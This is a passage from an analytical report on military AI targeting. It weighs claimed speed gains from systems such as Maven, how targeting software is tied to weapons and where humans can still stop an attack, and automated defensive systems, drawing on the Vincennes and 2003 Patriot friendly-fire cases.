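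Probasco's team didn't test the two cells against each other. In her comparison, Probasco doesn't define "performance" or give the number of targets, the time per target or the number of mistakes each cell made. The 2003 cell also worked in a real war, while the corps fired at practice targets with developers on hand to fix the software. The 20 people presumably don't include those developers or the people who labelled images to train the algorithms. A fairer count would include at least some of them, though it could still show a large reduction in staff.

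Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* reports a more ordinary gain. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the NGA's director, said that computer vision had helped analysts sort through 40 percent more imagery in a year. If the number of analysts stayed the same, each handled 1.4 times as much. This is consistent with the Scarlet Dragon result because looking through images is only one of a targeting cell's jobs, and the reported gain depends heavily on what people measure.

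### How the slowest steps limit the gain

Drew Cukor estimated that people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data. If software did all the gathering instantly, 3 of every 100 minutes of work would remain, so the work would go roughly 33 times as fast. To go any faster, analysts would have to work more quickly or software would have to do some of their analysis.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a tool speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole job becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*) times as fast. With *p* at 0.97, gathering data ten times as fast makes the whole job about 8 times as fast, and gathering it a hundred times as fast makes it about 25 times as fast. The maximum speedup depends heavily on Cukor's estimate of how much of their time analysts spent gathering data. If the share was 90 percent, the maximum is tenfold, and at 80 percent it is fivefold.

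The gain for a whole strike is smaller because analysts aren't the only people involved. In an invented example, the analysts need 100 minutes for the launcher, the officer needs 20 to check and approve the strike, and the battery crew needs 10 to fire, for a total of 130 minutes. Instant data gathering cuts the analysts' time to 3 minutes and the total to 33, which makes the strike about four times as fast. A commander who wants the strike sooner has little left to shorten except the officer's checks and the crew's work.

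The same reasoning applies to the other figures. The NGA official's tenfold and fivefold gains multiply to fifty, which is more than 33. If both describe the speed of the analysts' work, and Cukor's estimate is about right, then the software must have shortened the analysis as well as the gathering. Generating courses of action, the task in DASH, is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing a plan. If all 13 took equally long, doing one instantly would save less than 8 percent of the time.

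Computing can also become the slowest step. In Breaking Defense's *‘Success begets challenges’* (2024), Whitworth said Maven was running more models and making far more detections on the same computing power as in 2017, and was already starting to slow down.

### Whether AI set the pace in Iran

Manson told Hendrix that the first day's total of 1,000 targets "doesn't have to be because of AI". The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. Pigman writes only that Maven "can be assumed" to have played a central role.

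Planners can choose many targets long before a war. Headquarters, factories and fixed radar sites don't move, so staff can spend months on deliberate targeting. An air force with a finished list could strike 1,000 targets on the first day without finding any new ones. AI may have helped prepare the list, but the number of first-day strikes wouldn't show how long that took.

The supply of aircraft and munitions also limits how many targets a military can strike. If a fleet can fly 150 attack missions a day and hit three targets on each, it can strike only 450 a day, whether staff have approved 500 or 5,000. In Iran, the pace fell from more than 1,000 targets a day to between 300 and 500 within three weeks. This is more likely because the US was running through its prepared targets, or because aircraft, crews and weapons couldn't keep up the first day's pace, than because the software slowed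 down.

The later weeks may be better evidence of AI's effect than the first day. To keep striking 300 or more targets a day, the staff had to assess damage, decide what to attack again and probably find new targets. Klare reports that MSS can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. If so, MSS could have kept the list full after the prepared targets ran low. But this explanation is a guess, and it relies on descriptions from officials and suppliers with an interest in the system's success. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, notes that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

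### A fair comparison and military results

A fair experiment would randomly assign similar crews to work with or without the software, on problems they had trained for. Both groups would get the same data in the same condition. The measured time would run from the first detection to the decision to approve or reject the attack, including checks, plus any time people spent cleaning data for the software. Independent judges would count the wrong targets each group approved and the real ones it missed, and the organisers would publish results for every tool, not only the best.

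The Pentagon can't fight the same war with and without MSS, but it could publish more useful records than daily totals. The most informative would be the time from detection to decision for dynamic targets, such as the launcher, because staff can't prepare those targets in advance. Comparing those times with records from before MSS, for similar targets and rules of engagement, would give a much better measure of what the software changed. The number of targets that officers rejected would also help, because if they rejected none, the process may be faster because they checked less.

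Even a real gain in speed wouldn't show that the attacks achieved more. US officials credit Maven's speed with helping to disable Iranian forces quickly and keep them from recovering, according to Klare. The White House counts more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. These are totals of what American forces attacked, and they don't show how many launchers Iran could still use, how many strikes hit decoys, or how many had to be repeated. The first day's total also includes the school in Minab. If the staff rank targets well, those further down the list should matter less, so ten times as many strikes would probably achieve less than ten times as much.

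Bell's brigade offers limited evidence that saving time can improve results. In the exercise, its defence held against three chemical attacks and an attempt to break through with robots, and Bell credited the extra time it had to rehearse and prepare obstacles. But this is one commander's account, and no brigade without the software fought the same battle for comparison.

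## Systems that cannot fire until a person approves

In the launcher example, the battery crew needs ten minutes to fire after the officer approves the strike. That slows the attack but gives people time to cancel it. If an analyst notices a school bus pulling up beside the trees, the officer can still call the battery to stop the strike. When an armed force connects its targeting software more closely to its weapons, it shortens this delay and leaves less time to cancel.

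Usually, software paired with a weapon can prepare an attack, but a person must approve weapon release, the act that fires the weapon or commits it to an attack. The amount of work left for people after the software makes a recommendation varies a lot.

### Four ways to connect software to a weapon

In the loosest arrangement, the software only shows a recommendation, and a person passes the order on through a separate system, such as a radio or another computer network. The 18th Airborne Corps' points of interest for Ukraine worked roughly this way, since the Ukrainians decided whether to fire. Copying an order by hand takes time and can introduce mistakes, such as swapping the first two digits of a grid reference, which can move the target by several kilometres.

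With a digital order, the officer approves the strike and the software sends the coordinates directly to the equipment of whoever will fire, but a person at the weapon still has to act. The message to an aircraft that Rozouvan described was a digital order sent over Link 16, a data network that NATO forces use to exchange tracks and orders. The pilot's release of the missile is a second human decision, but it may add little scrutiny. A pilot who receives coordinates for a distant vehicle may be able to confirm that the order is genuine and that the aircraft is in a good position to fire, but not that the vehicle is really a launcher.

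A single approval removes that second decision, because software completes the path from sensor to weapon once the officer approves the target. After conversations with Palantir in May 2026, Rozouvan reported that users can automate parts of the company's platform so that once an operator approves a target, the system "connects the firing circuit from sensor to effector" (an effector is whatever acts on the target, usually a weapon). In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet. Polly Scully, Palantir's UK defence lead, said that a human remains in the loop but that the system can adapt to how far a military wants to automate targeting, within the law. Some European forces are apparently further ahead than others in connecting sensors to weapons automatically. All of this comes from the company that sells the platform, and it doesn't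 establish that any force has used a single approval in combat.

The sensor, guidance software and warhead are most tightly connected in a homing weapon, which carries all three in one body. The operator picks a target, often on the weapon's own video, and the weapon steers itself into it. Fire-and-forget missiles work this way, as do many loitering munitions, which are drones that wait over an area and destroy themselves when they strike a target. The drones that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025 had some of the same abilities. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could keep adjusting its path after losing the radio signal, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 article on the law and policy website Just Security.

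### The last chance to stop the attack

Suppose the officer approves the strike on the launcher at noon, and the school bus arrives soon afterwards. If the system only gives advice, the officer radios the battery, and the crew enters the coordinates and fires at 12:10. Until then, the officer can cancel the order and the crew can question it. At 700 metres per second, the missile takes about a minute to cover the forty kilometres, and in this example it can't receive a cancellation in flight. If the order arrives digitally, the crew doesn't have to retype the coordinates and fires at 12:08, but little else changes.

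If the system requires only one approval, a battery that is already loaded and aimed might fire ten seconds after the officer taps the screen. The officer has no realistic chance to reconsider unless the developers have added a delay and a cancel button.

Suppose a loitering munition is already circling overhead. Its operator selects the launcher at 12:01, and the munition dives for 15 seconds. If the munition accepts an abort command and the radio link works, the operator can break off the attack until the last few seconds of the dive. If the enemy has jammed the link, the operator cannot stop the attack after selecting the launcher.

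| Connection | What follows approval at 12:00 | Last chance to stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Officer radios the order; crew enters it and fires | Just before 12:10 |
| Digital order | Order appears on the crew's screen; crew fires | Just before 12:08 |
| Single approval | Software aims and fires within ten seconds | The tap at 12:00, unless the system has a cancel button |
| Homing weapon | Operator selects the launcher at 12:01; munition dives | Seconds before impact with a working link; otherwise 12:01 |

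The times are invented, but a tighter connection between the AI and the weapon doesn't always mean that the last chance to stop an attack comes earlier. The operator of the loitering munition watches the target almost until impact and may see the bus. The battery crew can't do anything about a bus that arrives during the missile's one-minute flight. But an advice-only system involves several people who might object, while the loitering munition may depend on one operator noticing their own mistake.

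A second person, like a second sensor, is a much better check when they have a different view of the target. If the crew sees only the coordinates the officer sent, it can refuse a badly formatted order or one to hit a no-strike site, but it cannot spot the milk tanker.

### What holds the weapon back

Designers and commanders can keep a weapon from firing until a person approves in several ways, and they usually combine them. The simplest is to keep the targeting software and the battery's fire control on separate networks. A person then has to transfer each order by hand, so a fault in the targeting software can't fire a missile. People tend to undo this separation for convenience. Staff tired of retyping coordinates may ask for a cable or a gateway, and a link added for an exercise may still be there when a war starts. The separation also doesn't catch a wrong recommendation that someone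 copies correctly.

Arming and consent switches interrupt the firing circuit itself. On many combat aircraft, the release button has no effect until the pilot turns on a master arm switch, which protects against stray signals and bumped buttons. But the switch usually isn't tied to a particular target. A crew that expects a busy hour may leave it on, and then crew members no longer have to stop between orders. A "switch" on a touchscreen may also be only software, with the same bugs as the rest of the system.

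A weapon can also reject any order that lacks a valid cryptographic code from an authorised sender. Including the time or a serial number in the code lets the weapon reject a genuine order that an enemy has recorded and sent again. A valid code proves which device or account sent the order, but an officer can still enter the wrong coordinates, and anyone who picks up an unlocked tablet can send an order from it. Cancellations are harder to secure, because requiring a code means an expired key could block one, while requiring no code would let an enemy cancel every attack.

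Limits on area and time stop a weapon from attacking outside a set boundary or after a set deadline. If approval to strike a location expires after five minutes, the weapon can't use it an hour later to attack a different vehicle parked there. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek* reports that planners using software from Anduril, an American defence-technology company, can set a boundary for drones to patrol and require the drones to request permission before engaging. A boundary fails if the drone has the wrong position, for example because the enemy is sending false satellite-navigation signals. It also can't protect a civilian bus that drives into the permitted area.

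Air-defence commanders use weapon-control orders to set how sure a crew must be before firing. Under "weapons hold", crews fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire at targets they have positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at anything they haven't identified as friendly. Changing from tight to free makes an unknown aircraft a permitted target, which endangers friendly aircraft with broken identification transponders. The orders fail if they reach only some units, or if a crew treats a software label as a positive identification. Crews may work under the same orders when an air-defence system can fire automatically.

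Designers have to decide what a drone will do if it loses its link to the operator. It might return home, circle until contact resumes, crash itself somewhere empty, or continue to a target the operator has already chosen. An enemy can defeat a drone that returns home by jamming its link, but if the drone is designed to continue, nobody can cancel the attack. US policy restricts which targets a semi-autonomous weapon may attack after losing its link, but even a target the operator chose can drive into a village while the drone is out of contact.

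### Barriers that a commander can remove overnight

Some of these barriers are easier to remove than others. If no wire connects the software to the launcher, someone has to design, install and probably test one. A commander can quickly change a weapon-control order from tight to free by sending a message. A commander can also quickly drop a rule that a second officer must review every target, unless the system requires that officer's login to proceed.

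The manufacturer might write a software limit into code that users can't change, or offer it as a setting on the planning screen. Anduril's permission requirement appears to be a setting, since planners choose it before the flight along with the boundary and the formation. If so, the same drone with the same software could fly with the requirement one day and without it the next, and look no different from outside.

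A limit written into software still depends on who can change the code. Under Pentagon guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026, developers are to treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A lock on weapon release should count as safety-critical. The rule reduces the risk that a careless update removes the lock, but it can't stop an authorised developer from removing it on purpose.

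An outsider can judge how firm a barrier is by how long it would take to remove, who would have to agree, and whether anyone else would notice. By that test, a missing connection is a much stronger barrier than a crew's habit of waiting. But firm barriers also have drawbacks. A drone that needs permission for every attack can't attack at all if the enemy jams its link, so a force that expects heavy jamming will want a way to bypass that requirement. Orders can also tighten control more quickly than software changes can. After a mistaken strike, a commander can put every battery on weapons hold within minutes, while a software fix might take weeks.

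### Altius and Switchblade

Some weapons can technically do more than their users allow. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate with each other to search and attack. The company has marketed Altius as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive described an operator in the loop in a 2023 interview, saying that the operator must make the final decision to engage or abort once an Altius identifies a possible target.

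Just Security attributes this restriction to both "system design and standard operating procedure" but doesn't say how much each contributes. If only the procedure prevents an Altius from attacking without permission, an order to its crew would be enough to change that, but if the design does, Anduril would probably have to change the software.

A person who makes the final decision on which targets to engage is usually said to be "in the loop," but Anduril has also used "on the loop" for that role. When an audience member asked how autonomous fighters would avoid attacking friendly forces, a company representative named Levin promised a "human on the loop" who would make those decisions, according to Aerospace America's *Anduril Industries Talks Autonomy, Fury’s History-Making Flight and What Comes Next*.

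The Switchblade 600, a loitering munition from the American company AeroVironment, started with a smaller gap between what it could do on its own and what operators let it do. Earlier versions could keep pursuing a target after losing their data link, a much more limited ability than choosing the target themselves. Operators selected the target, flew the munition most of the way and gave up control only in the final dive. Newer Switchblades add automatic target recognition, which points out possible targets while the operator stays in the loop, according to Defense-Aerospace's *AeroVironment Expands Switchblade Family with 400, 300 Block 20 Upgrades*. The US Army first bought from the new generation in February 2026, in a $186 million order that included the Switchblade 600 Block 2, according to ASDNews' *AV Receives $186M US Army Delivery Order for Next-Gen Switchblade Systems* (2026).

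AeroVironment's chief executive, Wahid Nawabi, said in Breaking Defense's *Following Replicator win, AeroVironment sees strong demand for Switchblade, loitering munitions* (2024) that the goal was fully autonomous weapons that operate in swarms without needing an operator in the loop. He added that the military's "rules of engagement" determine whether that ability may be used, and that the company has no say in them. AeroVironment also sells Red Dragon, an attack drone whose program director described its control as "optional man in the loop", according to TWZ's *Red Dragon Highly-Autonomous One-Way Attack Drone Unveiled*.

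Nawabi's division of labour is common and reasonable, since few people would want a manufacturer to decide when an army may fire. But it means that what prevents a weapon from firing without a person can change as the technology improves. An early Switchblade needed an operator partly because it couldn't find a target by itself. Once a munition can, the main barrier may be the rules of engagement, which are orders rather than technical limits.

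Both companies have a reason to exaggerate what their weapons could do if the military let them. *Anduril CEO* (Albergotti, 2025) reported a wave of bad news about Anduril's crashing drones, failing undersea vehicles and testing mishaps, which the company defended as trial and error. A drone that confuses tanks with tractors in bad light is limited by its technology as well as by policy. Just Security also notes that such policies often come from technical limits, including unexpected interactions with the environment and the risk of hacking. If so, commanders may relax the rules as the weapons become more reliable, and their restraint so far may be a poor guide to what they will allow later.

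### Who authorises the missiles of uncrewed fighters

The US Air Force is also buying jet-powered drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026 it awarded production contracts for Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). Their main job at first will be air-to-air combat, where a person has less time to decide than when the target is a launcher parked under trees, and where the crewed fighters are nearby.

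The clearest public account of who approved a shot comes from an Australian test in December 2025. Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a similar drone, flew with a crewed F/A-18F fighter and an E-7A, a radar aircraft that manages air battles. The fighter identified and tracked a target drone, and all three aircraft shared the data. The MQ-28 moved into position, an operator aboard the E-7A authorised the engagement, and the MQ-28 destroyed the target with an AIM-120 missile, according to Boeing (2025). The company calls this an "autonomous weapon engagement", but only the flying and the firing sequence were autonomous, and a person chose to attack that target.

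The YFQ-44A fired its first AIM-120 in July 2026, over the Mojave Desert in California. *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) cites Anduril as saying that its software received a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired as instructed. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* says the operator was on the ground and the computer resumed control to release the missile. The operator's order appears to have been the only human approval, because nobody was in the aircraft to pull a trigger afterwards.

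The target was digital rather than a real aircraft, and an Air Force spokesperson told Stassis that the missile was inert. The test showed that an operator's command could travel through the software and launch a missile, but it provided very little evidence of whether the aircraft could tell an enemy from a friend in a crowded sky.

In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), the US Air Force promises that the decision to release any weapon stays "exclusively with a human operator", but it doesn't define how specific that decision has to be. In the same release, General Dale White, who oversees the program, says the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". This is consistent with the promise if the pilot approves one target and the software then works out the range, angle and moment of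 launch. It is harder to reconcile if "parameters" could mean any hostile aircraft in a certain area for the next ten minutes, which the promise seems to rule out.

The YFQ-42A followed in November 2026, firing an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay at a digital target (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*). The Air Force's promise covers the whole program, so it should apply to this aircraft too. Earlier flights with inert weapons had checked that the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely (Airforce Technology, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*).

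In a war, the person giving approval may be flying a fighter. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad tactical commands in flight, and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. The Air Force didn't disclose the simulated combat tasks, so the test doesn't show how a pilot would approve a shot. Unlike an operator in a radar aircraft, who can concentrate on the engagement, a fighter pilot may have to approve it while avoiding a missile.

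### One operator, many drones

The Air Force plans to have 500 of these aircraft ready for combat by 2032, and one person will often have to direct several. Anduril showed reporters how this might work at a Texas airfield in September 2024. A single technician controlled four small jets by voice and keyboard. When a simulated enemy approached, the software requested permission to intercept, and the technician sent all four drones. After the enemy entered a no-fly zone, the software requested permission again, and the technician ordered one drone to engage. It fired a simulated missile.

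The technician gave one approval for the group to move and another for a single aircraft to fire. In the order to fire, the technician specified which aircraft would shoot but not its target. The target was obvious because there was only one enemy in the sky, but with ten, the operator would have to specify which one or leave that choice to the software. Air & Space Forces Magazine, whose travel Anduril paid for, cautioned that it was impossible to know how much of the demonstration the company had programmed in advance.

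The number of drones that one person can supervise depends on how often they find something and how long each check takes. Suppose each drone reports a possible target every ten minutes, and the operator needs 30 seconds to look at the video and decide. Twenty drones produce two reports a minute, which fills all of the operator's time. In general, the operator can keep up only if

drones × reports per minute per drone × minutes per check < 1.

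Delays become a problem before that limit. If reports arrive at random and every check takes exactly 30 seconds, the average wait before a check begins is 30 × *u* ÷ (2 × (1 − *u*)) seconds, where *u* is the share of the operator's time spent on checks. With ten drones, *u* is 0.5 and the average wait is 15 seconds. With 18 drones, *u* is 0.9 and the average wait is two and a quarter minutes, long enough for a truck at 60 kilometres an hour to travel more than two kilometres. With 100 drones, the operator would have to decide every six seconds to keep up. That number is plausible, since an Anduril product could let one operator control "hundreds" of autonomous systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Anduril’s new tech could allow single operator to control ‘hundreds’*.

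Better detectors would help by sending fewer false reports. More operators would also help, but would reduce the staff savings that make swarms attractive. Otherwise, the operator can check each target less carefully or approve several at once.

US policy allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then search for the tanks one by one, or whether the commander who approved the attack would be responsible if the drones hit an unlawful target.

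If the tanks scatter immediately at 30 kilometres an hour, each can be up to ten kilometres away after 20 minutes. A group that once fitted into a single field could then be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres, which may also contain other tanks, including friendly ones of the same type. Finding a tank there doesn't show that it belonged to the original formation unless a sensor has tracked it all the way. If none has, a drone that attacks the tank is close to choosing a new target without a person's approval.

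The case for letting the swarm continue is that the tanks are still lawful enemy targets and that recalling the drones would reward the enemy for driving apart. That argument is fair in an empty desert but much weaker near a town, because the commander weighed the likely harm to civilians for one field, not for the streets the tanks have since entered.

A force could limit the problem by making each approval more specific. The officer could approve ten tracked vehicles inside a marked area until 12:20, with no more than ten munitions, instead of approving "the tanks". The officer could also require a new request if a track breaks or a vehicle leaves the area. Software could enforce most of these terms. But they would also create more requests for the operator, who with 100 drones already has only six seconds for each.

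## Defensive weapons that fire on their own under supervision

Ships and air-defence units have long had weapons that can find a target and fire at it while a person watches. US policy calls these operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems. The operator is "on the loop", meaning able to step in and stop the weapon. Armed forces use these systems mainly against missiles, rockets and shells, which may arrive before a crew can identify them. US policy exempts many of them from the special review that other autonomous weapons need.

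### What Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot can do alone

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship from missiles that have got past its other defences. According to the U.S. Department of War, it automatically searches for, evaluates, tracks and fires at threats, then checks whether it has destroyed them. The current version adds a camera and control stations that let operators look at a target before the gun fires, according to *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer, RTX. These help with small boats, helicopters and drones, which are easier to confuse with harmless traffic than a missile flying just above the water. The US Army uses a land version against rockets and mortar shells.

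Aegis is a much larger system that links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. The crew chooses how automatically it operates. In some settings a person must authorise each shot, while in the most automatic one Aegis can fire at any tracked object that meets conditions the crew entered beforehand. In 1988 it could not recognise what type of aircraft it was tracking. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) that identifying the type was "still a matter for human judgment".

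The Army's Patriot can fire on its operator's command or by itself. Even in automatic mode, the operator can halt an engagement or abort the missile in flight. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an Army psychologist's account of more than 35 years' experience with the system, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American missile shield of the early 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there are no airliners. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among other air traffic, and its automatic mode gives operators few points at which they can influence a decision without stopping it.

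Public descriptions of all three suggest that they fire according to fixed rules. Such a rule might classify as a threat anything that flies towards the ship above a certain speed, inside a certain distance and without a friendly reply. Engineers can test such a rule at its limits, but it goes wrong in cases nobody foresaw. There is no public evidence that any of the three uses a model trained on data to decide when to fire, though machine learning may help sort radar tracks in newer versions. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, mentions that developers were pursuing more artificial intelligence to reduce Patriot's identification errors, but doesn't specify what kind.

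### How much time a crew has

A ship's radar cannot see a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. Radio waves bend slightly around the Earth, which extends the radar's view a little beyond what an eye at the same height would see. A standard approximation gives the distance in kilometres as

4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height),

with both heights in metres. If the radar is 20 metres up and the missile flies at 5 metres, the distance is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 kilometres. A missile at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that in about 92 seconds. One at 850 metres per second takes about 32.

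The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the system needs six seconds to confirm the track, the ship's interceptor flies at 900 metres per second, and the crew wants to destroy the missile at least five kilometres away. The interceptor needs between five and six seconds to fly that far, so the crew has to fire at least that long before the missile comes within five kilometres. To leave time for a second shot, including three seconds to see whether the first one missed, it has to fire even earlier.

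| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From horizon to impact | 92 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Left for deciding, with one shot | 64 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Left for deciding, with time for a second shot | 52 seconds | None |

A person could reasonably approve a shot at the slower missile. Against the faster one, a person already looking at the right screen might approve a shot in 15 seconds, but the ship would have to give up its second shot. If four fast missiles arrive together, one operator has less than four seconds for each. Hawley thinks ballistic missiles are also too fast for a person to directly control every step.

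The warning time depends partly on where the sensors are. A radar aircraft at 9,000 metres could in principle see the same missile 400 kilometres away, which is 22 minutes of flight at the lower speed and almost 8 at the higher one. That helps only if the enemy launches from far away and the aircraft can pass its data to the ship. An enemy battery on a nearby coast can reduce the warning to seconds, whatever radar is used. The case for automatic fire is therefore strongest for a lone ship facing fast missiles or many at once, and much weaker for a fleet with a radar aircraft overhead and a single slow missile to stop.

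### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighters. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles and shot down the airliner, which had about 290 people on board. The captain had turned a firing key, so Aegis did not fire on its own.

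The first serious error involved a transponder, the radio device that answers an identification signal with a code. An operator had selected the airliner as it took off, but for almost 90 seconds the area from which his console received replies stayed over the airfield instead of moving with the aircraft. The console picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and the operator announced an F-14 fighter. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an officer had a sailor check the airline schedule, but the sailor overlooked the flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the schedule crossed a time zone.

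The second error concerned altitude. The ship's recordings show the airliner climbing all the way from take-off, but in the last minute an operator repeatedly reported that it was descending and speeding up. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning he expected an attack and unconsciously made the data fit. The captain's air-defence adviser passed on the reports without checking them, though his console would have shown the climb. The adviser said afterwards that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable, not to the data. The captain's large screens could not show altitude in real time.

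The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but held off until it was at about 10.

The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. This is the incident's best evidence for trusting the machine. But senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the final report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft was still heading for the ship and not answering warnings. If Crowe was right, an automatic system that fired at every unidentified aircraft behaving this way would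 also have shot down the airliner.

Crowe asked the Navy to consider showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and to make crucial information stand out. The investigators recommended research on combat stress, clearer radio warnings and better briefings on airline traffic. The Secretary of Defense approved the report, with his commanders' changes, and sent it to the Navy for action in August 1988. The report records what the Navy was supposed to fix, so it is weaker evidence than a later test of the repaired system would be.

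### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot did well at its main job during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot crews had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that none did any damage. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Two of the 11 engagements by American units were therefore against friendly aircraft.

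In the first case, Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had less than ten seconds to decide, according to Hawley, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

Commanders then tried to add a second check of each target. They left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Before the second shooting, radar interference created a false ballistic-missile track. The officer in charge at the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for a shot, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The missile searched for a ballistic missile that didn't exist and found the F/A-18. Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew for certain what it had hit.

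In a third incident, a Patriot radar targeted an American F-16. The pilot fired first and disabled the battery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. No American soldiers were hurt.

The Defense Science Board found several causes. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and batteries often had weak links to other radars and headquarters. Crews had also learned to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks, but nearly everything in the sky was friendly. There were about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and only nine ballistic missiles. If Patriot had misclassified just one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would still have produced about four false targets. This is the same base-rate problem as with the missile launchers hidden among 100,000 vehicles, except that Patriot could fire on a false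 alarm by itself.

The Army had plenty of warning. Exercises had already shown that Patriot positively identified too few aircraft, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Earlier tests had also revealed errors in classifying targets, but the crews' training didn't include that information. Hawley had written a paper on the dangers of automated air defence in 1992. Twelve years later, an investigator told him that it had "predicted everything that happened" to Patriot in Iraq.

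### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which has authority over Patriot's shots, made the quickest change. After the second shooting, it barred Patriot crews from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for a crew to ask permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of use. No Patriot fired again during the invasion, and the Iraqis launched no more missiles that the crews might have needed to intercept. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

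The Army's 2003 briefing recommended running Patriot manually and making every effort to keep batteries from operating alone. The Army later rewrote the software and tried out a coordination centre at the battalion command post, so that the decision to fire would no longer rest on two people in a van. It also began teaching crews to question the system's classifications.

These changes helped less than the Army had hoped. In tests of the new software, crews still shot at simulated friendly aircraft far too often, and many of the human errors from Iraq reappeared. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred when a test departed from its script, and that training was not much longer. He also argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. That seems to describe the F/A-18 case, in which a person gave an order and the system treated it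 as permission to fire.

### Drones near cities and airliners

The usual argument for allowing these weapons rests on four conditions: the warning is too short for a person to approve each shot, the targets are military objects such as missiles, the weapon defends a limited area, and a person can intervene. A warship far from land with supersonic missiles heading for it comes close to meeting all four, but a base on the edge of a city may not.

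A small drone flying at 30 metres per second and detected three kilometres away gives 100 seconds of warning, slightly more than the slower missile did. One operator can look at one drone in that time. If 20 drones arrive together, the operator has five seconds for each, and the case for automatic fire becomes much stronger. Airliners are faster but much larger, and a radar can usually follow them for several minutes, so lack of time can't justify firing automatically at everything that flies.

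The type of target is a bigger problem. Anti-ship missiles carry no people, and few harmless objects look like them on radar. But a small drone near a city may belong to an attacker, a police force or a hobbyist. Commanders could limit automatic fire to objects that move like missiles, which would protect most airliners. But that limit would not have saved the F/A-18, because Patriot misidentified it as a ballistic missile.

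A boundary around the defended site also protects less than it seems to. Flight 655 was inside its assigned air corridor, and such corridors covered at least half of the navigable waters of the Persian Gulf. Bullets that miss over the open sea mostly fall into the water, but over a city they may fall on people. A laser that misses a drone can shine past it towards an aircraft. Early in 2026 the Pentagon lent an anti-drone laser called LOCUST to the US border agency for use at Fort Bliss, beside El Paso and its airport. Briefly's *Defending the Homeland*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the agency didn't coordinate its test with the Federal Aviation Administration. Nothing in that account suggests that the laser fired on its own, but it shows how easily a counter-drone weapon can become a hazard to people who control other aircraft.

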